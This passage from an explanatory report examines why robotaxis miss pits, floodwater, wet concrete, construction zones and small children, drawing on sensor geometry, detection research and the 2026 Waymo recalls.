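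Higher resolution does not change how much of the hole is in view. At 34 m, even a perfect sensor 2 m above the road can see only the top 12 cm of the far wall. The visible depth is proportional to the sensor's height, so a roof lidar at 2 m can see four times as far down into a distant pit as a lidar at 0.5 m.

Better sensors therefore remove part of the problem. A modern sensor set can plausibly collect enough measurements of a large pit on a city street before the car has to brake. Smaller holes and higher speeds remain difficult. In every case, the software still has to interpret a few unusual measurements as a hole, and it may never have been trained to do so.

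### Learned maps of the road surface

Some newer software estimates the height of the road instead of searching for a particular pattern. *FastRSR* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks that do this, one using images from a single camera and the other using images from a stereo pair. Both produce a grid of the road seen from above, with a height for each cell. A hole should appear as a group of low cells, without the software having to recognise it as a hole first.

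For each cell, the network assigns probabilities to a set of possible heights and outputs their weighted average. The possible heights are closely spaced around the normal road level and sparser above and below it, which suits ordinary bumps and potholes. But they all lie within a preset range, so a deep pit can register only as the lowest height in that range. Averaging also causes errors when the network is uncertain. For example, if it assigns equal probability to intact road and a 20 cm drop, it outputs a 10 cm dip.

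Zhao and colleagues trained and tested their networks on recordings of real roads from *RSRD* (2023), a dataset of about 16,000 pairs of stereo images with measured distances. The single-camera network reduced the average height error by more than 6 per cent compared with earlier methods. That average covers the whole road surface, most of which has no holes, so a network could improve it by measuring flat asphalt slightly better while still missing a trench.

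Learned occupancy methods estimate whether each small block of space around the car is filled, and can do so even for blocks that the sensors could not measure. Hines and colleagues thought that predictions for unmeasured blocks might help their robots, but worried that a network trained for accuracy would report impassable drops where there were none. On city streets the opposite error, missing a real drop, seems more likely. Almost every hidden patch of a street is intact road, so a network can be right nearly all the time by predicting road everywhere.

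Better training data would help, but examples of holes are scarce. *Adaptive-Mask Fusion Network for Segmentation of Drivable Road and Negative Obstacle* (2023) introduced what it described as the largest dataset of its kind, recorded with a stereo camera on a vehicle in sun, snow and shadow. Only 748 of the 8,752 images contained a hole or other negative obstacle, and they came from just 20 recorded sequences, so many probably show the same few holes. Another dataset, Pothole-600, has only 67 pairs of images despite its name, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025). That survey calls outlining potholes in images underexplored.

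### Research on potholes, and a recent test on city roads

Much of the extensive research on potholes serves road maintenance. *Computer Vision for Road Imaging and Pothole Detection* (2022) explains that inspectors still found most potholes by eye and that researchers wanted to automate the work. Detection for self-driving cars became a goal more recently. A maintenance vehicle can record a pothole as it drives past or over it, but a robotaxi has to find the hole while there is still room to stop.

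Some of the cheapest detection methods are useless for avoiding a hole because they register it only when a wheel hits it. *From Cloud to Edge* (2026) describes systems that detect this jolt with the motion sensor in a phone or car. The paper also says that most research detects or measures potholes without assessing how urgent one is for a particular vehicle. Stereo cameras and lidar can measure a pothole's shape. *iWatchRoad* (2025) describes such equipment as costly and complex for surveying a city's roads, but a robotaxi already carries much of it.

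Ming, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran a more relevant test in *LOGOS*, using lidar recordings from city roads and an open mine to find small obstacles, including potholes and cracks. They selected 1,270 scans from 55 drives that contained such obstacles and labelled every point by hand.

Their software fits small flat patches to the lidar points and rejects patches that do not join smoothly to their neighbours. It blends the remaining patches into a continuous road surface and measures how far each lidar point lies above or below it. On city roads, it treats any point more than 5 cm below the surface as part of a hole.

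Ming and colleagues' method detected raised objects in the middle of the road more accurately than holes. Its F1 score, which combines missed points and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, was 0.676 for raised objects and 0.345 for holes. Both scores were the highest among the methods they compared. The method and the human labellers agreed on only about 21 per cent of the points that either marked as part of a hole. A simpler method that treats the road as one flat plane scored 0.048 for holes.

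Accuracy on the same test was 99.7 per cent. Almost all the points were ordinary road, so software that never reported a hole could also have scored very high. A company that quoted only this figure would mislead people about how well its cars detect holes.

These scores count lidar points, so they do not directly measure how often a robotaxi would miss an obstacle. A car might brake correctly after recognising only a third of the points in a hole. The test also combined city and mine data, and its holes were smaller and shallower than a construction pit. All the selected scans contained obstacles, so the results do not show how often the software would raise a false alarm on an ordinary street.

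Large pits could be easier to detect because more scan lines land on the far wall. However, the method labels only points that the lidar measured, so it has nothing to label where the pulses returned no data. It skips areas with too few points and estimates the road height there from the surroundings. This generally makes it more reliable on sparse data, but it could also produce a smooth road surface across an open pit.

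Ming and colleagues do not break down their results for holes by distance, which determines whether a car can stop. There appears to be no published test of a car with a current robotaxi's sensors approaching a large open pit at city speed, though operators may have run such tests privately. A useful test would vary the size of the pit, the lighting and the car's speed, and record how far away the car was when its software first detected the hole. It would also need to include many miles of ordinary road, to measure how often the same software detects a hole that does not exist.

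## Why are floodwater, wet concrete and grey objects on grey roads misread?

While a distant hole gives a robotaxi's sensors very little to measure, floodwater and wet concrete can give them plenty. But those measurements may look like ordinary road, because both surfaces are flat, roughly level with the street and often grey. A small grey animal can also blend into asphalt, at least for a camera at night.

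A car can drive into such a hazard because its sensors do not register it, because its software takes it for road, or because its software recognises it but keeps the car going anyway. Better sensors may help in the first case but not in the third.

### Contrast for cameras, lidar and radar

A camera can distinguish an object from the road only if the two differ in brightness, colour or texture. At night a small difference may not be enough, because the number of photons that reach a pixel varies randomly by about the square root of the average. Suppose a cat reflects 10 per cent more light than the asphalt around it. In good light, a pixel might collect 10,000 photons from the asphalt and 11,000 from the cat, a difference ten times the random variation of about 100. When it is dark enough that the asphalt gives only 100 photons, the cat gives 110, and the difference is no larger than the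 random variation.

Software can recover much of the difference by combining pixels. If each pixel covers 0.01°, a cat 15 cm high and 25 cm long fills about 1,000 pixels at 34 m, the stopping distance from 40 mph. Averaging them cuts the random variation by a factor of about 32, so in principle the cat stands out even in the dark. But averaging does not remove real differences in the road's appearance, such as patches, stains and shadows, which may also be 10 per cent lighter or darker than their surroundings. *Cooperative Saliency-based Obstacle Detection and AR Rendering for Increased Situational Awareness* (Arvanitis, Stagakis and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier pothole detector that relied on texture alone and could not easily tell a shadow from a hole.

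Colour affects lidar much less, because lidar measures distance. A pulse that hits the cat 10 cm above the road at 34 m would otherwise have hit the road about 1.8 m farther away, so the cat's points are clearly out of place. But a lidar with scan lines 0.2° apart and points 0.136° apart along each line puts only about four points on the cat at 34 m and about 16 at 17 m. Very dark fur may return too little light to register, and software that ignores low objects to avoid false alarms may discard the points. A hazard level with the road has no height to measure, so only the strength of the returning light can distinguish it.

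Radar detects objects by the radio waves they reflect. Metal reflects them strongly, but plastic, dry wood and small animals reflect them weakly. The echo also weakens with the fourth power of distance, so doubling an object's distance cuts the returned energy to a sixteenth. Radar can often pick out a faint object by its motion, but it can't distinguish a cat sitting still from the surrounding road this way, because both approach the car at the same speed.

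### Why water is difficult

Still water acts partly as a mirror. A pulse from a lidar 2 m above the road meets a pool 34 m away at an angle of 3.4° to the surface. At that angle, a smooth water surface reflects about 70 per cent of the light, according to the Fresnel equations. For a pool 17 m away, it reflects about half. The reflected light travels away from the car, and little of the light that enters the water comes back, so the pool appears as a gap in the point cloud.

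Sometimes the reflected pulse hits something beyond the pool, such as a parked car, and returns by the same route. Software that calculates positions as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line will place the car upside down below the road.

Arvanitis and colleagues mention a method that finds water-filled potholes by searching lidar data for large areas with no measurements. But such gaps have other causes, and in heavy rain a thin layer of water covers much of an ordinary street.

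Floodwater is often muddy, and rain or a current ripples its surface. The mud and ripples reflect some light back to the lidar, so the lidar may measure a flat surface that looks like good road. In a camera image, muddy water can resemble wet asphalt, and still water reflects the sky and nearby buildings. Radar helps little, because a flat pool reflects most radio waves away from the car, as smooth asphalt does.

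A car that recognises water must still judge whether it can drive through. If it stopped for every puddle, the service would be useless in rain. The danger depends mainly on depth and current, but cameras, lidar and radar cannot reliably measure the depth of muddy water from a distance. A 2.2-tonne car with a 9 m² footprint floats once the water rises about 25 cm above its underside, if little leaks in. A current can push it off the road in shallower water, because the tyres lose grip as the water lifts the car.

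One way to estimate the depth is to subtract the road's mapped height from the height of the water's surface. If the water's edge is at 100.5 m above sea level and the map puts the lowest point of the road at 100.1 m, the water there is 40 cm deep. This requires precise heights from both the map and the sensors, and it underestimates the depth if the flood has washed part of the road away.

### The Waymo flood recall

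On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a San Antonio road with a 40 mph speed limit. It "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026). About two weeks earlier, another empty Waymo car had been stranded in floodwater elsewhere in the city. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

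Waymo's account of the accident on 20 April suggests that the car detected the hazard but made the wrong decision. The sensors registered the water and the software recognised that it might be impassable, but the car continued. Waymo told NHTSA that on higher-speed roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a lane that might be too flooded to cross. Similarly, when a Waymo car hit a utility pole in Phoenix in 2024, the software had detected the pole but treated it as something that would do little harm.

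Waymo left the field for the cause blank, so the reason for that decision is unknown. The software may have recognised the water but underestimated its depth or the probability of danger. It may also have been weighted against stopping on a fast road, where a stationary car could be hit from behind. That would explain why the defect concerns only higher-speed roads, but the recall documents do not confirm it. A lack of room to stop is less likely. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, a car travelling at 40 mph needs about 52 m to stop, and Waymo described a decision to continue slowly, not late braking.

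On the same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) but did not change how a car responds to deep water. On 24 April, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) later reported that Waymo had pulled all of these vehicles from service, but the recall report describes only limits on when and where they could drive.

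NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May. In its letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the agency told Waymo to file an amended report because the company had not yet described a final remedy.

### The later floods

Restrictions based on weather warnings work only if the warning comes before the flooding. On the day of the San Antonio accident, two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. In Atlanta on 20 May, however, an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road and got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood alert. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported that Waymo uses those alerts to plan its operations.

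A passenger in Atlanta, Rachel Knudsen, told a local television station that her Waymo got past one pool of water, then hit a second without slowing as much as she expected, according to The Washington Times (2026). Her account is not enough to establish what went wrong, if anything did. The software may have mistaken the second pool for road, or detected the water and estimated that it was shallow enough to cross.

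Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and San Antonio had been closed since April. It later paused service in Nashville too, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, told Transport Topics that pausing was the responsible choice in the short term. But he argued that a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather, and that Waymo would probably need much more driving data from floods, perhaps collected with humans at the wheel.

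Passengers in San Antonio could use the service again in September. Waymo had changed its alerts so that the fleet would react faster to heavy rain, and had updated the software to detect floodwater better and adjust the car's route, CultureMap San Antonio reported. It is unclear whether this update is the final remedy that NHTSA had asked Waymo to describe, which the recall documents from May list as still in development. Waymo did report a software remedy for a separate recall involving freeway construction zones, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

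On 18 November the cars had the opposite problem, stopping during heavy rain in San Francisco. One Waymo stopped in a flooded crosswalk, where other drivers had to go around it, and another sat in the middle of a road while its passenger was told to stay inside. Waymo paused the service, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Stopping may have been the safest choice for each car if its software could not determine the water's depth. But cars that stop more readily for dangerous water will also stop more often for harmless water, and a stationary car can block an ambulance or leave its passenger in a rising flood.

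### Cruise's car in wet concrete

In August 2023 an empty Cruise car drove into freshly poured concrete in San Francisco and got stuck. Cruise's workers hauled it out before the concrete set. Paul Harvey, a resident who photographed the car, guessed that "it thinks it's a road", according to Digital Trends' *An autonomous car in San Francisco got stuck in wet concrete*.

His guess is plausible, because fresh concrete is flat and grey and gives a lidar almost no height difference to measure. But Cruise had not explained the accident when Digital Trends published its article. The car may instead have failed to respond to cones or barriers around the work, if there were any. If Harvey was right, a higher-resolution lidar would probably not have helped much, because it would only have measured the same flat surface in more detail.

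### Flagging whatever does not look like road

Developers cannot train a network on every object that might lie in a street. A typical segmentation network, which labels each pixel of an image, has a fixed list of classes such as road, car and person. It has to give a sofa cushion one of those labels, and "road" may be the best match. Anomaly detection instead flags anything that does not look like road, even if the software has not learned what it is.

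A simple version uses the network's own uncertainty. For each pixel, the network assigns a probability pₖ to each class k, and the anomaly score is

s = 1 − max pₖ

where max pₖ is the highest of those probabilities. If the network is 97 per cent sure that a pixel shows road, the score is 0.03. If it gives a pixel on the cushion 45 per cent for road, 30 per cent for pavement and 25 per cent for vehicle, the score is 0.55. The weakness of this method is that a network can be confident and wrong. If it is 97 per cent sure that a grey cat is road, the cat scores as low as the asphalt.

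Some methods use a second network to fill in part of the image with plausible road surface, then compare the result with the real image. Others paste random objects into training images to train the network to give unfamiliar things a high score. All of these methods work less well when contrast is low, because they depend on appearance. Lidar methods that flag points above or below the road surface avoid that problem, but they cannot flag wet concrete that is level with the road.

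Researchers compare camera methods on public benchmarks. Lost and Found, released in 2016, contains stereo camera recordings from a car approaching small objects, such as crates and toys, that researchers had placed on roads. Its labels mark the pixels that each object fills. SegmentMeIfYouCan, from 2021, has one test for unfamiliar objects anywhere in the image and another for obstacles on the road, which scores only the road area. Its organisers keep the correct answers private so that developers cannot tune their software to them.

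Researchers often measure false alarms on these benchmarks with FPR95, the share of ordinary pixels that the software wrongly flags when its detection threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of obstacle pixels. If the road fills a million pixels and FPR95 is only 0.1 per cent, the software still wrongly flags 1,000 pixels in every image, about as many as the cat fills at 34 m. The software can filter out these pixels if they are scattered, but the car may brake if they form one patch.

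Counting pixels also gives nearby objects too much weight. An object 10 m away fills 16 times as many pixels as the same object 40 m away, so software can flag 95 per cent of obstacle pixels and still miss most of the distant objects, which a fast car needs to detect. SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore also scores whole objects. An operator would still need to know how many false alarms the software produces per mile of ordinary driving, which cannot be measured from a set of selected images. Testing was worse for potholes. Arvanitis and colleagues found that most researchers had used their own data, so nobody could compare the methods directly.

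### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Low contrast is a bigger problem for Tesla's robotaxis, which rely on cameras, than for Waymo's and Zoox's, which also have lidar and radar. On 3 October 2026, Tesla moved the end of its daily service in Austin from 10 pm to 11 pm. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that the main remaining task was to avoid hitting pets that are hard to see in the dark, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) presented this as his explanation for why the service could not run later.

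His post gave no figures, mentioned no actual collision with a pet, and did not make clear whether the 11 pm limit depended on this work, as OKDiario's *El robotaxi de Tesla en Austin ya circula hasta las 23:00* (2026) pointed out. The service ran until midnight when it started in June 2025, according to Playtech's *Elon Musk explică de ce Tesla Robotaxi nu circulă toată noaptea*, but its cars carried safety drivers at first.

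Tesla argues that people drive mainly by sight, so good enough cameras and neural networks should be able to drive as well or better. Playtech also lists lower cost and simpler hardware among the advantages. Musk argues that Tesla can extract more information from very dark images by analysing photon counts, and has called lidar "a fool's errand", as Potter recalled in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*.

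Some of this is convincing. In the earlier example, a camera has about 1,000 pixels on the cat at 34 m, compared with four lidar points. Headlights can supply some of the missing light. More sensors also do not prevent every failure, since Waymo's car in the San Antonio accident had lidar and radar and had recognised the water. But human eyesight is a poor standard for this task, because people also struggle to see a grey cat on a dark road.

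The main argument for lidar is that it fails for different reasons than a camera does. Suppose that at night the cameras miss one cat in 100 and the lidar misses one in 50. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same cat only once in 5,000 encounters. The real benefit is smaller, because a small, distant animal is difficult for both to detect. A car that brakes whenever either sensor reports something will also have more false alarms, while one that brakes only when both do will miss about three cats in 100, more than with either sensor alone. Operators can reduce this problem by combining the raw measurements before the software identifies objects, as Waymo does.

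The regulator NHTSA is investigating nine crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that requires a person at the wheel. The investigation does not cover Tesla's robotaxis. OKDiario reported that the agency wants to know whether the system detects when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view, and whether it warns the driver in time. A pedestrian died in one of the crashes, according to Boston 25 News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears*.

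Accident records cannot yet settle the dispute. In September 2026, Tesla had slightly more than 200 robotaxis operating without safety drivers, while Waymo had more than 4,000. The companies also drive in different places and at different hours, so even a large difference in their crash rates might have little to do with their sensors. William Riggs, who directs a research programme on autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times that there was not enough data to show that any one type of self-driving technology was safer than the rest.

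## Why do robotaxis enter construction sites that are fenced or signed?

A robotaxi can avoid most construction pits without detecting the pits themselves, because road crews usually surround them with cones, barriers and signs, which sensors can detect much more easily than a hole. If the software recognizes from these markers that an area is closed, the car can stay out whatever is inside. Yet robotaxis have repeatedly driven past such markers, and Cruise's documents described a car that drove up to an occupied pit with cones around it.

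### From markers to a closed area

A single cone does not close a road. Cones also stand beside parked utility vans and along lanes that are open to traffic. To stay out of a closed area, the software has to do four things:

1. Detect enough of the markers while there is still room to stop or change lanes.
2. Join them into a boundary and work out which side of it is closed.
3. Let that boundary override the map, which may still show an open lane.
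4. Choose a path that respects the closure, even when another goal favours driving into it.

A modern car should be able to detect cones fairly easily. At 78 m, the stopping distance from 65 mph, the lidar in the earlier example would place two or three scan lines on a 70 cm cone, and one or two on a second cone 40 m farther away. For a camera with 0.01° pixels, the second cone would be about 34 pixels tall, and its bright colour would make it easier to detect.

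Joining the cones is harder. Suppose a crew places ten cones 40 m apart in a row, and the software connects two cones only if they are less than 50 m apart. If it misses one of the eight cones between the ends, it leaves an 80 m gap that looks like an opening. If the software detects each cone with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others, it detects all eight only about two-thirds of the time. With a limit of 100 m, the line breaks only if the software misses two neighbouring cones, which happens about 2 per cent of the time. But the higher limit also makes the software connect unrelated cones, which could make it treat an open lane as closed. Tracking cones over time helps, because the software may detect a cone a moment after missing it.

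The map affects how much evidence the software needs. In terms of probability,

O = O₀ × L₁ × L₂

where O₀ is the odds that the lane is closed before the car detects any markers, L₁ and L₂ are how many times likelier each of two independent clues is in a closed lane than in an open one, and O is the resulting odds. Suppose one lane in 1,000 is closed, and a cone at the lane's edge is 50 times likelier if the lane is closed. The cone alone raises the probability of a closure to about 5 per cent. A flashing arrow board of the same strength raises it to about 71 per cent. If the software trusts its map so much that it expects only one closure in 100,000 lanes, the same two clues raise the probability to just 2 per cent. A neural network may not calculate these odds explicitly, but it can learn to trust a map too much in the same way.

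A robotaxi may drive into a closed lane even when its software has detected a possible closure. Planning software often gives each option penalties for collision risk, hard braking and broken traffic rules, then picks the option with the lowest total. For example, if a truck ahead brakes suddenly, staying behind it might carry a penalty of 30 for hard braking, while entering a closed lane carries a penalty of 100. If the software estimates a 20 per cent chance that the next lane is closed, the expected penalty for entering it is only 20, so the car swerves into it. A closed lane is also likely to be empty, so the software may rate it as the safest place on the road.

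### Missing, moved and hidden markers

Wind and passing vehicles knock cones over, and workers move them to let trucks in, which can leave gaps wide enough for a robotaxi. A human driver can still recognize the closure from the excavator behind the gap or the workers' clothing. Software can use these clues too, but only if its developers have trained it to connect them with a closure. Missing a closure sign on a ramp without a barrier is riskier, because there may be nothing else to stop the car.

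Closures differ between sites, so a particular arrangement of cones, trucks and signs may be new to the software even if the operator has prepared for work zones. Auto Connected Car News' *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* says freeway work zone markings vary between states and contractors. It calls these zones an edge case, a rare situation that a system may handle badly, but The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* calls them "a daily feature of American freeways". They are common enough for an operator to prepare for them before it offers freeway rides.

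Markers can also disappear from view. In May 2026 a Waymo car stopped for a police officer who was directing traffic by hand, but vehicles crossing the intersection then hid the officer. When the way ahead cleared, the car drove on without the officer's permission and hit another vehicle, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. The software had recognised the order to stop but did not keep following it while the officer was out of sight. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November. Software that stops tracking a cone when a truck passes in front of it could make a similar mistake at a work zone.

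### The pit in Chongqing

On 6 August 2025, a robotaxi run by Apollo Go, the ride-hailing service of the Chinese company Baidu, fell into a construction pit about three metres deep in Yongchuan, a district of Chongqing. Its only passenger was unhurt. Witnesses said that barricades and warning signs surrounded the pit, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. It was unclear whether the car hit a barricade before it fell.

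The Standard gives no cause, so any explanation is a hypothesis. The software may have failed to detect the barricades, or it may have detected them but classified them as harmless or the road beyond as open. The barricades may have had a gap, perhaps because someone had moved one, or the witnesses may have described barricades that workers put up or rearranged after the accident. A fault in the steering, the brakes or the car's estimate of its own position could also have sent the car into a hazard that the software had recognised.

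Baidu employs remote drivers in Yongchuan who can use a steering wheel and pedals to take control of a car. The Standard reports that they intervene when a car has a problem, but does not say whether anyone did so in this case. If a car alerts them only when it detects a problem, it may not alert them when it misclassifies a closed road as open.

Recordings from the car could narrow down the possibilities by showing whether the software had reported the barricades and how it had classified them. Photographs of the site from just before the accident would show whether there was a gap.

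Baidu responded that safety was its "top priority" and that its fleet had driven more than 100 million km without a "liability accident". That record is weak evidence that the cars can avoid pits, because it excludes accidents for which Baidu was not held liable and does not show how many open excavations the cars had passed.

### Waymo's cars in freeway work zones

Much more is known about Waymo's cars, which entered closed freeway lanes or work zones at least 24 times in 2026. The table draws on Waymo's filings to NHTSA and on Tiền Phong's account of a later filing.

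| Date | Entries | Markers | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Ramp closure signs | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Cones | Stopped freeway service on 19 May |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Cones, patrol cars or work vehicles | Limited where the cars could drive |
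| 9 November | 3 | Cones | Added further limits on 10 and 11 November |

Waymo's Safety Board decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles because of the first 13 entries. In Phoenix the cars did not recognise the closure signs and drove past them into planned work zones. Waymo could have kept the cars out of these zones by adding the planned closures to their maps, without improving their perception. In the Bay Area the cars drove between the cones that separated a closed lane from an open one.

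Five of the Phoenix entries happened on one day, and all seven Bay Area entries happened on another. It is unclear from the filings whether several cars entered the same site. If they did, a prompt alert after the first entry could have kept the others away.

Waymo said the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. It did not name the other hazards and left the cause field blank. The two explanations can overlap, as in the braking truck example, where uncertainty about the closure leads the software to give more weight to another danger.

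A passenger's account fits the filing's description of cars driving at speed through these zones. Elliot Slade said that he and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo in May when it passed construction signs and flashing lights and "sped up". Police chased the car, which eventually left the highway for a residential area, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It is unclear from his account whether the software missed the signs or recognised them and kept going.

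Waymo told NHTSA in an amended filing that it began installing a remedy on 16 June and had updated every affected car by 29 June. The new software was meant to recognise freeway work zones better, give them more priority over other hazards and slow the car when it might be inside one. It also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles in those zones. Waymo also changed its procedures for avoiding planned closures and made more remote assistance available to cars that had entered a zone. At 65 mph a car covers about 145 m in five seconds, so remote staff are more likely to help it leave a zone than to stop it from entering.

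Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. KFBK News Radio's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) reported on 30 July that the cars were back on freeways in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The service expanded to Austin's freeways in September.

### The second recall

The remedy did not prevent further entries. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, and briefly used the shoulder before police blocked its way. Waymo's limits of 6 November also did not prevent the three entries on 9 November.

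California's DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Before the ban is lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company is continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reported that Waymo may run these tests outside California.

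On 19 November Waymo filed another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. It reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane entries since 1 October. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that, as of 30 November, the company had no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways. Waymo told Engadget that the recalls were "standard steps" in refining its technology (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

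Waymo counted 13 entries over 38 days in the spring and 11 over 40 days in the autumn, so the June update did not solve the problem, even though recognising work zones was one of its main aims. Whether the update helped at all is unclear from these totals, because the cars may have driven more freeway miles or passed more work zones in the autumn. Waymo's account of what marked the closures also changed, from signs and cones to a mixture that included patrol cars.

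### The cost of stopping

A car that is unsure whether a road is closed can stop. In January 2023, an empty Waymo car drove into a street construction site in San Francisco and stopped in front of a large trench, where it stayed, blocking the street. The local news site SFist, citing a video of the scene, reported that workers tried unsuccessfully to help the car by moving some of the cones.

Waymo said its software may pull over or stop when it is "not sure of the semantics", that is, of what the objects around the car mean. It also said its assistance team had resolved the problem within a few minutes. But the car had entered the site, so it had either missed the closure or recognised it too late. The video does not show whether the car stopped because it detected the trench, the cones or the workers.

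A few minutes' delay is better than driving into a trench, but a large fleet also passes many work sites where the road is open. If 4,000 cars each passed ten such sites a week and stopped unnecessarily at 1 per cent of them, they would block a street 400 times a week. Some of the stopped cars could get in the way of construction vehicles.

Stopping is more dangerous on a freeway, so operators have a reason to make their cars slow down instead, as Waymo's did in the flood recall. The June update also made cars slow down rather than stop for suspected work zones. Slowing down gives the software more time to recognise the markers and shortens the stopping distance, but a car that keeps moving can still reach the workers or an open excavation.

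## Do pedestrian detectors miss children more often than adults?

Cruise's cars lacked a reliable child classifier, but failing to detect a child at all is more dangerous than failing to classify one. In published tests, publicly available camera-based detectors missed children more often than adults, by about 20 percentage points in a comparison of eight detectors. It is unclear how much of that gap comes from children's size, and how much would remain in a robotaxi with lidar and tracking.

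### Fewer pixels and fewer lidar points

A person's height in a camera image is

h = fH/R

where h is the height in pixels, H is the person's real height in metres, R is the distance in metres, and f is the camera's focal length expressed in pixels. A camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60° view has an f of about 1,660. At 40 m, an adult 1.7 m tall is about 71 pixels high in its image, and a toddler of 0.85 m is about 35.

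The number of lidar points on a person is roughly

N = HW/(Rα)²

where W is the person's width in metres and α is the angle between neighbouring measurements in radians. With measurements 0.2° apart in both directions, an adult 0.5 m wide returns about 44 points at 40 m. A toddler 0.3 m wide returns about 13, because the toddler is both shorter and narrower.

The table applies both formulas at 40 m and at the stopping distances used earlier.

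| Distance | Adult, pixels high | Toddler, pixels high | Adult, lidar points | Toddler, lidar points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 m (stop from 25 mph) | 166 | 83 | 241 | 72 |
| 34 m (stop from 40 mph) | 83 | 42 | 60 | 18 |
| 40 m | 71 | 35 | 44 | 13 |
| 78 m (stop from 65 mph) | 36 | 18 | 11 | 3 |

At 25 mph, the sensors collect plenty of data on a toddler in plain view before the car has to brake, but the margin is much smaller at 40 mph. A higher-resolution camera would help. If a 17-megapixel camera like Waymo's had 5,000 pixels across the same 60° view, the toddler would be about 92 pixels high at 40 m, although software may shrink images before processing them to save time.

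*AmodalBox* (2026) suggests how much the number of lidar points can affect detection. Its tool, which automatically labels objects in recordings, was tested on nuScenes, a public set of driving data. It detected 63 per cent of pedestrians with 6 to 15 points and 98.6 per cent of those with more than 40. Part of this difference comes from the tool's design, because it skips an alignment step for pedestrians with 15 points or fewer. OpenBox, another labelling tool in the same test, detected 66 per cent of the first group and 68 per cent of the second.

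Detectors built for driving also depend on the number of lidar points. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) tested five lidar detectors on recordings from winter roads and found that the point count was one of the best predictors of whether they detected an object. But on one of the two datasets the correlation was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match, so other factors mattered too. *MR-LiDAR* (2026), a test of roadside lidars, found that detectors generally had more trouble with bicycles and e-bikes than with cars, but that lidars with 80 or 128 scan lines generally missed fewer objects.

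### Few examples, unusual postures and hidden bodies

Children are scarce in the images that researchers use to train and test detectors. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) found that children made up 7 per cent of the people in a set of photographs from the French research institute INRIA, although people under 15 made up 18 per cent of France's population. He suggested that many children are at school when such pictures are taken. *Generalized Few-Shot 3D Object Detection of LiDAR Point Cloud for Autonomous Driving* (2023) counted only 141 children in the nuScenes driving dataset, 122 in the training recordings and 19 in the test recordings.

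The small share of children in training data matters because a network learns by reducing its total error. If 3 per cent of the people in the data are children, and the network is equally bad at detecting children and adults, halving its errors on children reduces the total by only 1.5 per cent. The standard nuScenes test also merges children, adults, police officers and construction workers into one "pedestrian" class, so a detector can get an excellent score while missing most of the children.

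Children also move differently. Brandão pointed out that they run, play and bend down to pick things up, so their outlines vary more than those of adults walking along a pavement.

Finally, children are more easily hidden from view. A parked car's bonnet 0.75 m high hides an adult standing right behind it up to about mid-thigh, but hides all except the top 10 cm of a toddler. An adult walking beside a child can also block the view. Better detection cannot reveal a child who is completely hidden, so the car also has to drive at a suitable speed.

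### Tests with age labels

In an early test of the age gap, Brandão took the results of 33 detectors on the INRIA photographs and labelled each of the 589 pedestrians as a child or an adult. The 24 best detectors all missed children more often than adults, with miss rates about 1.4 times as high on average. The average gap was 7 percentage points (the paper gives it as 0.07 "percentage points", but its figures are fractions).

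All 24 detectors were tested on the same children, about 41 in total, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If a few of those children happened to be hard to detect, every detector would have done worse. The photographs also showed streets and other urban scenes but were not taken from cars, and most of the detectors are now obsolete.

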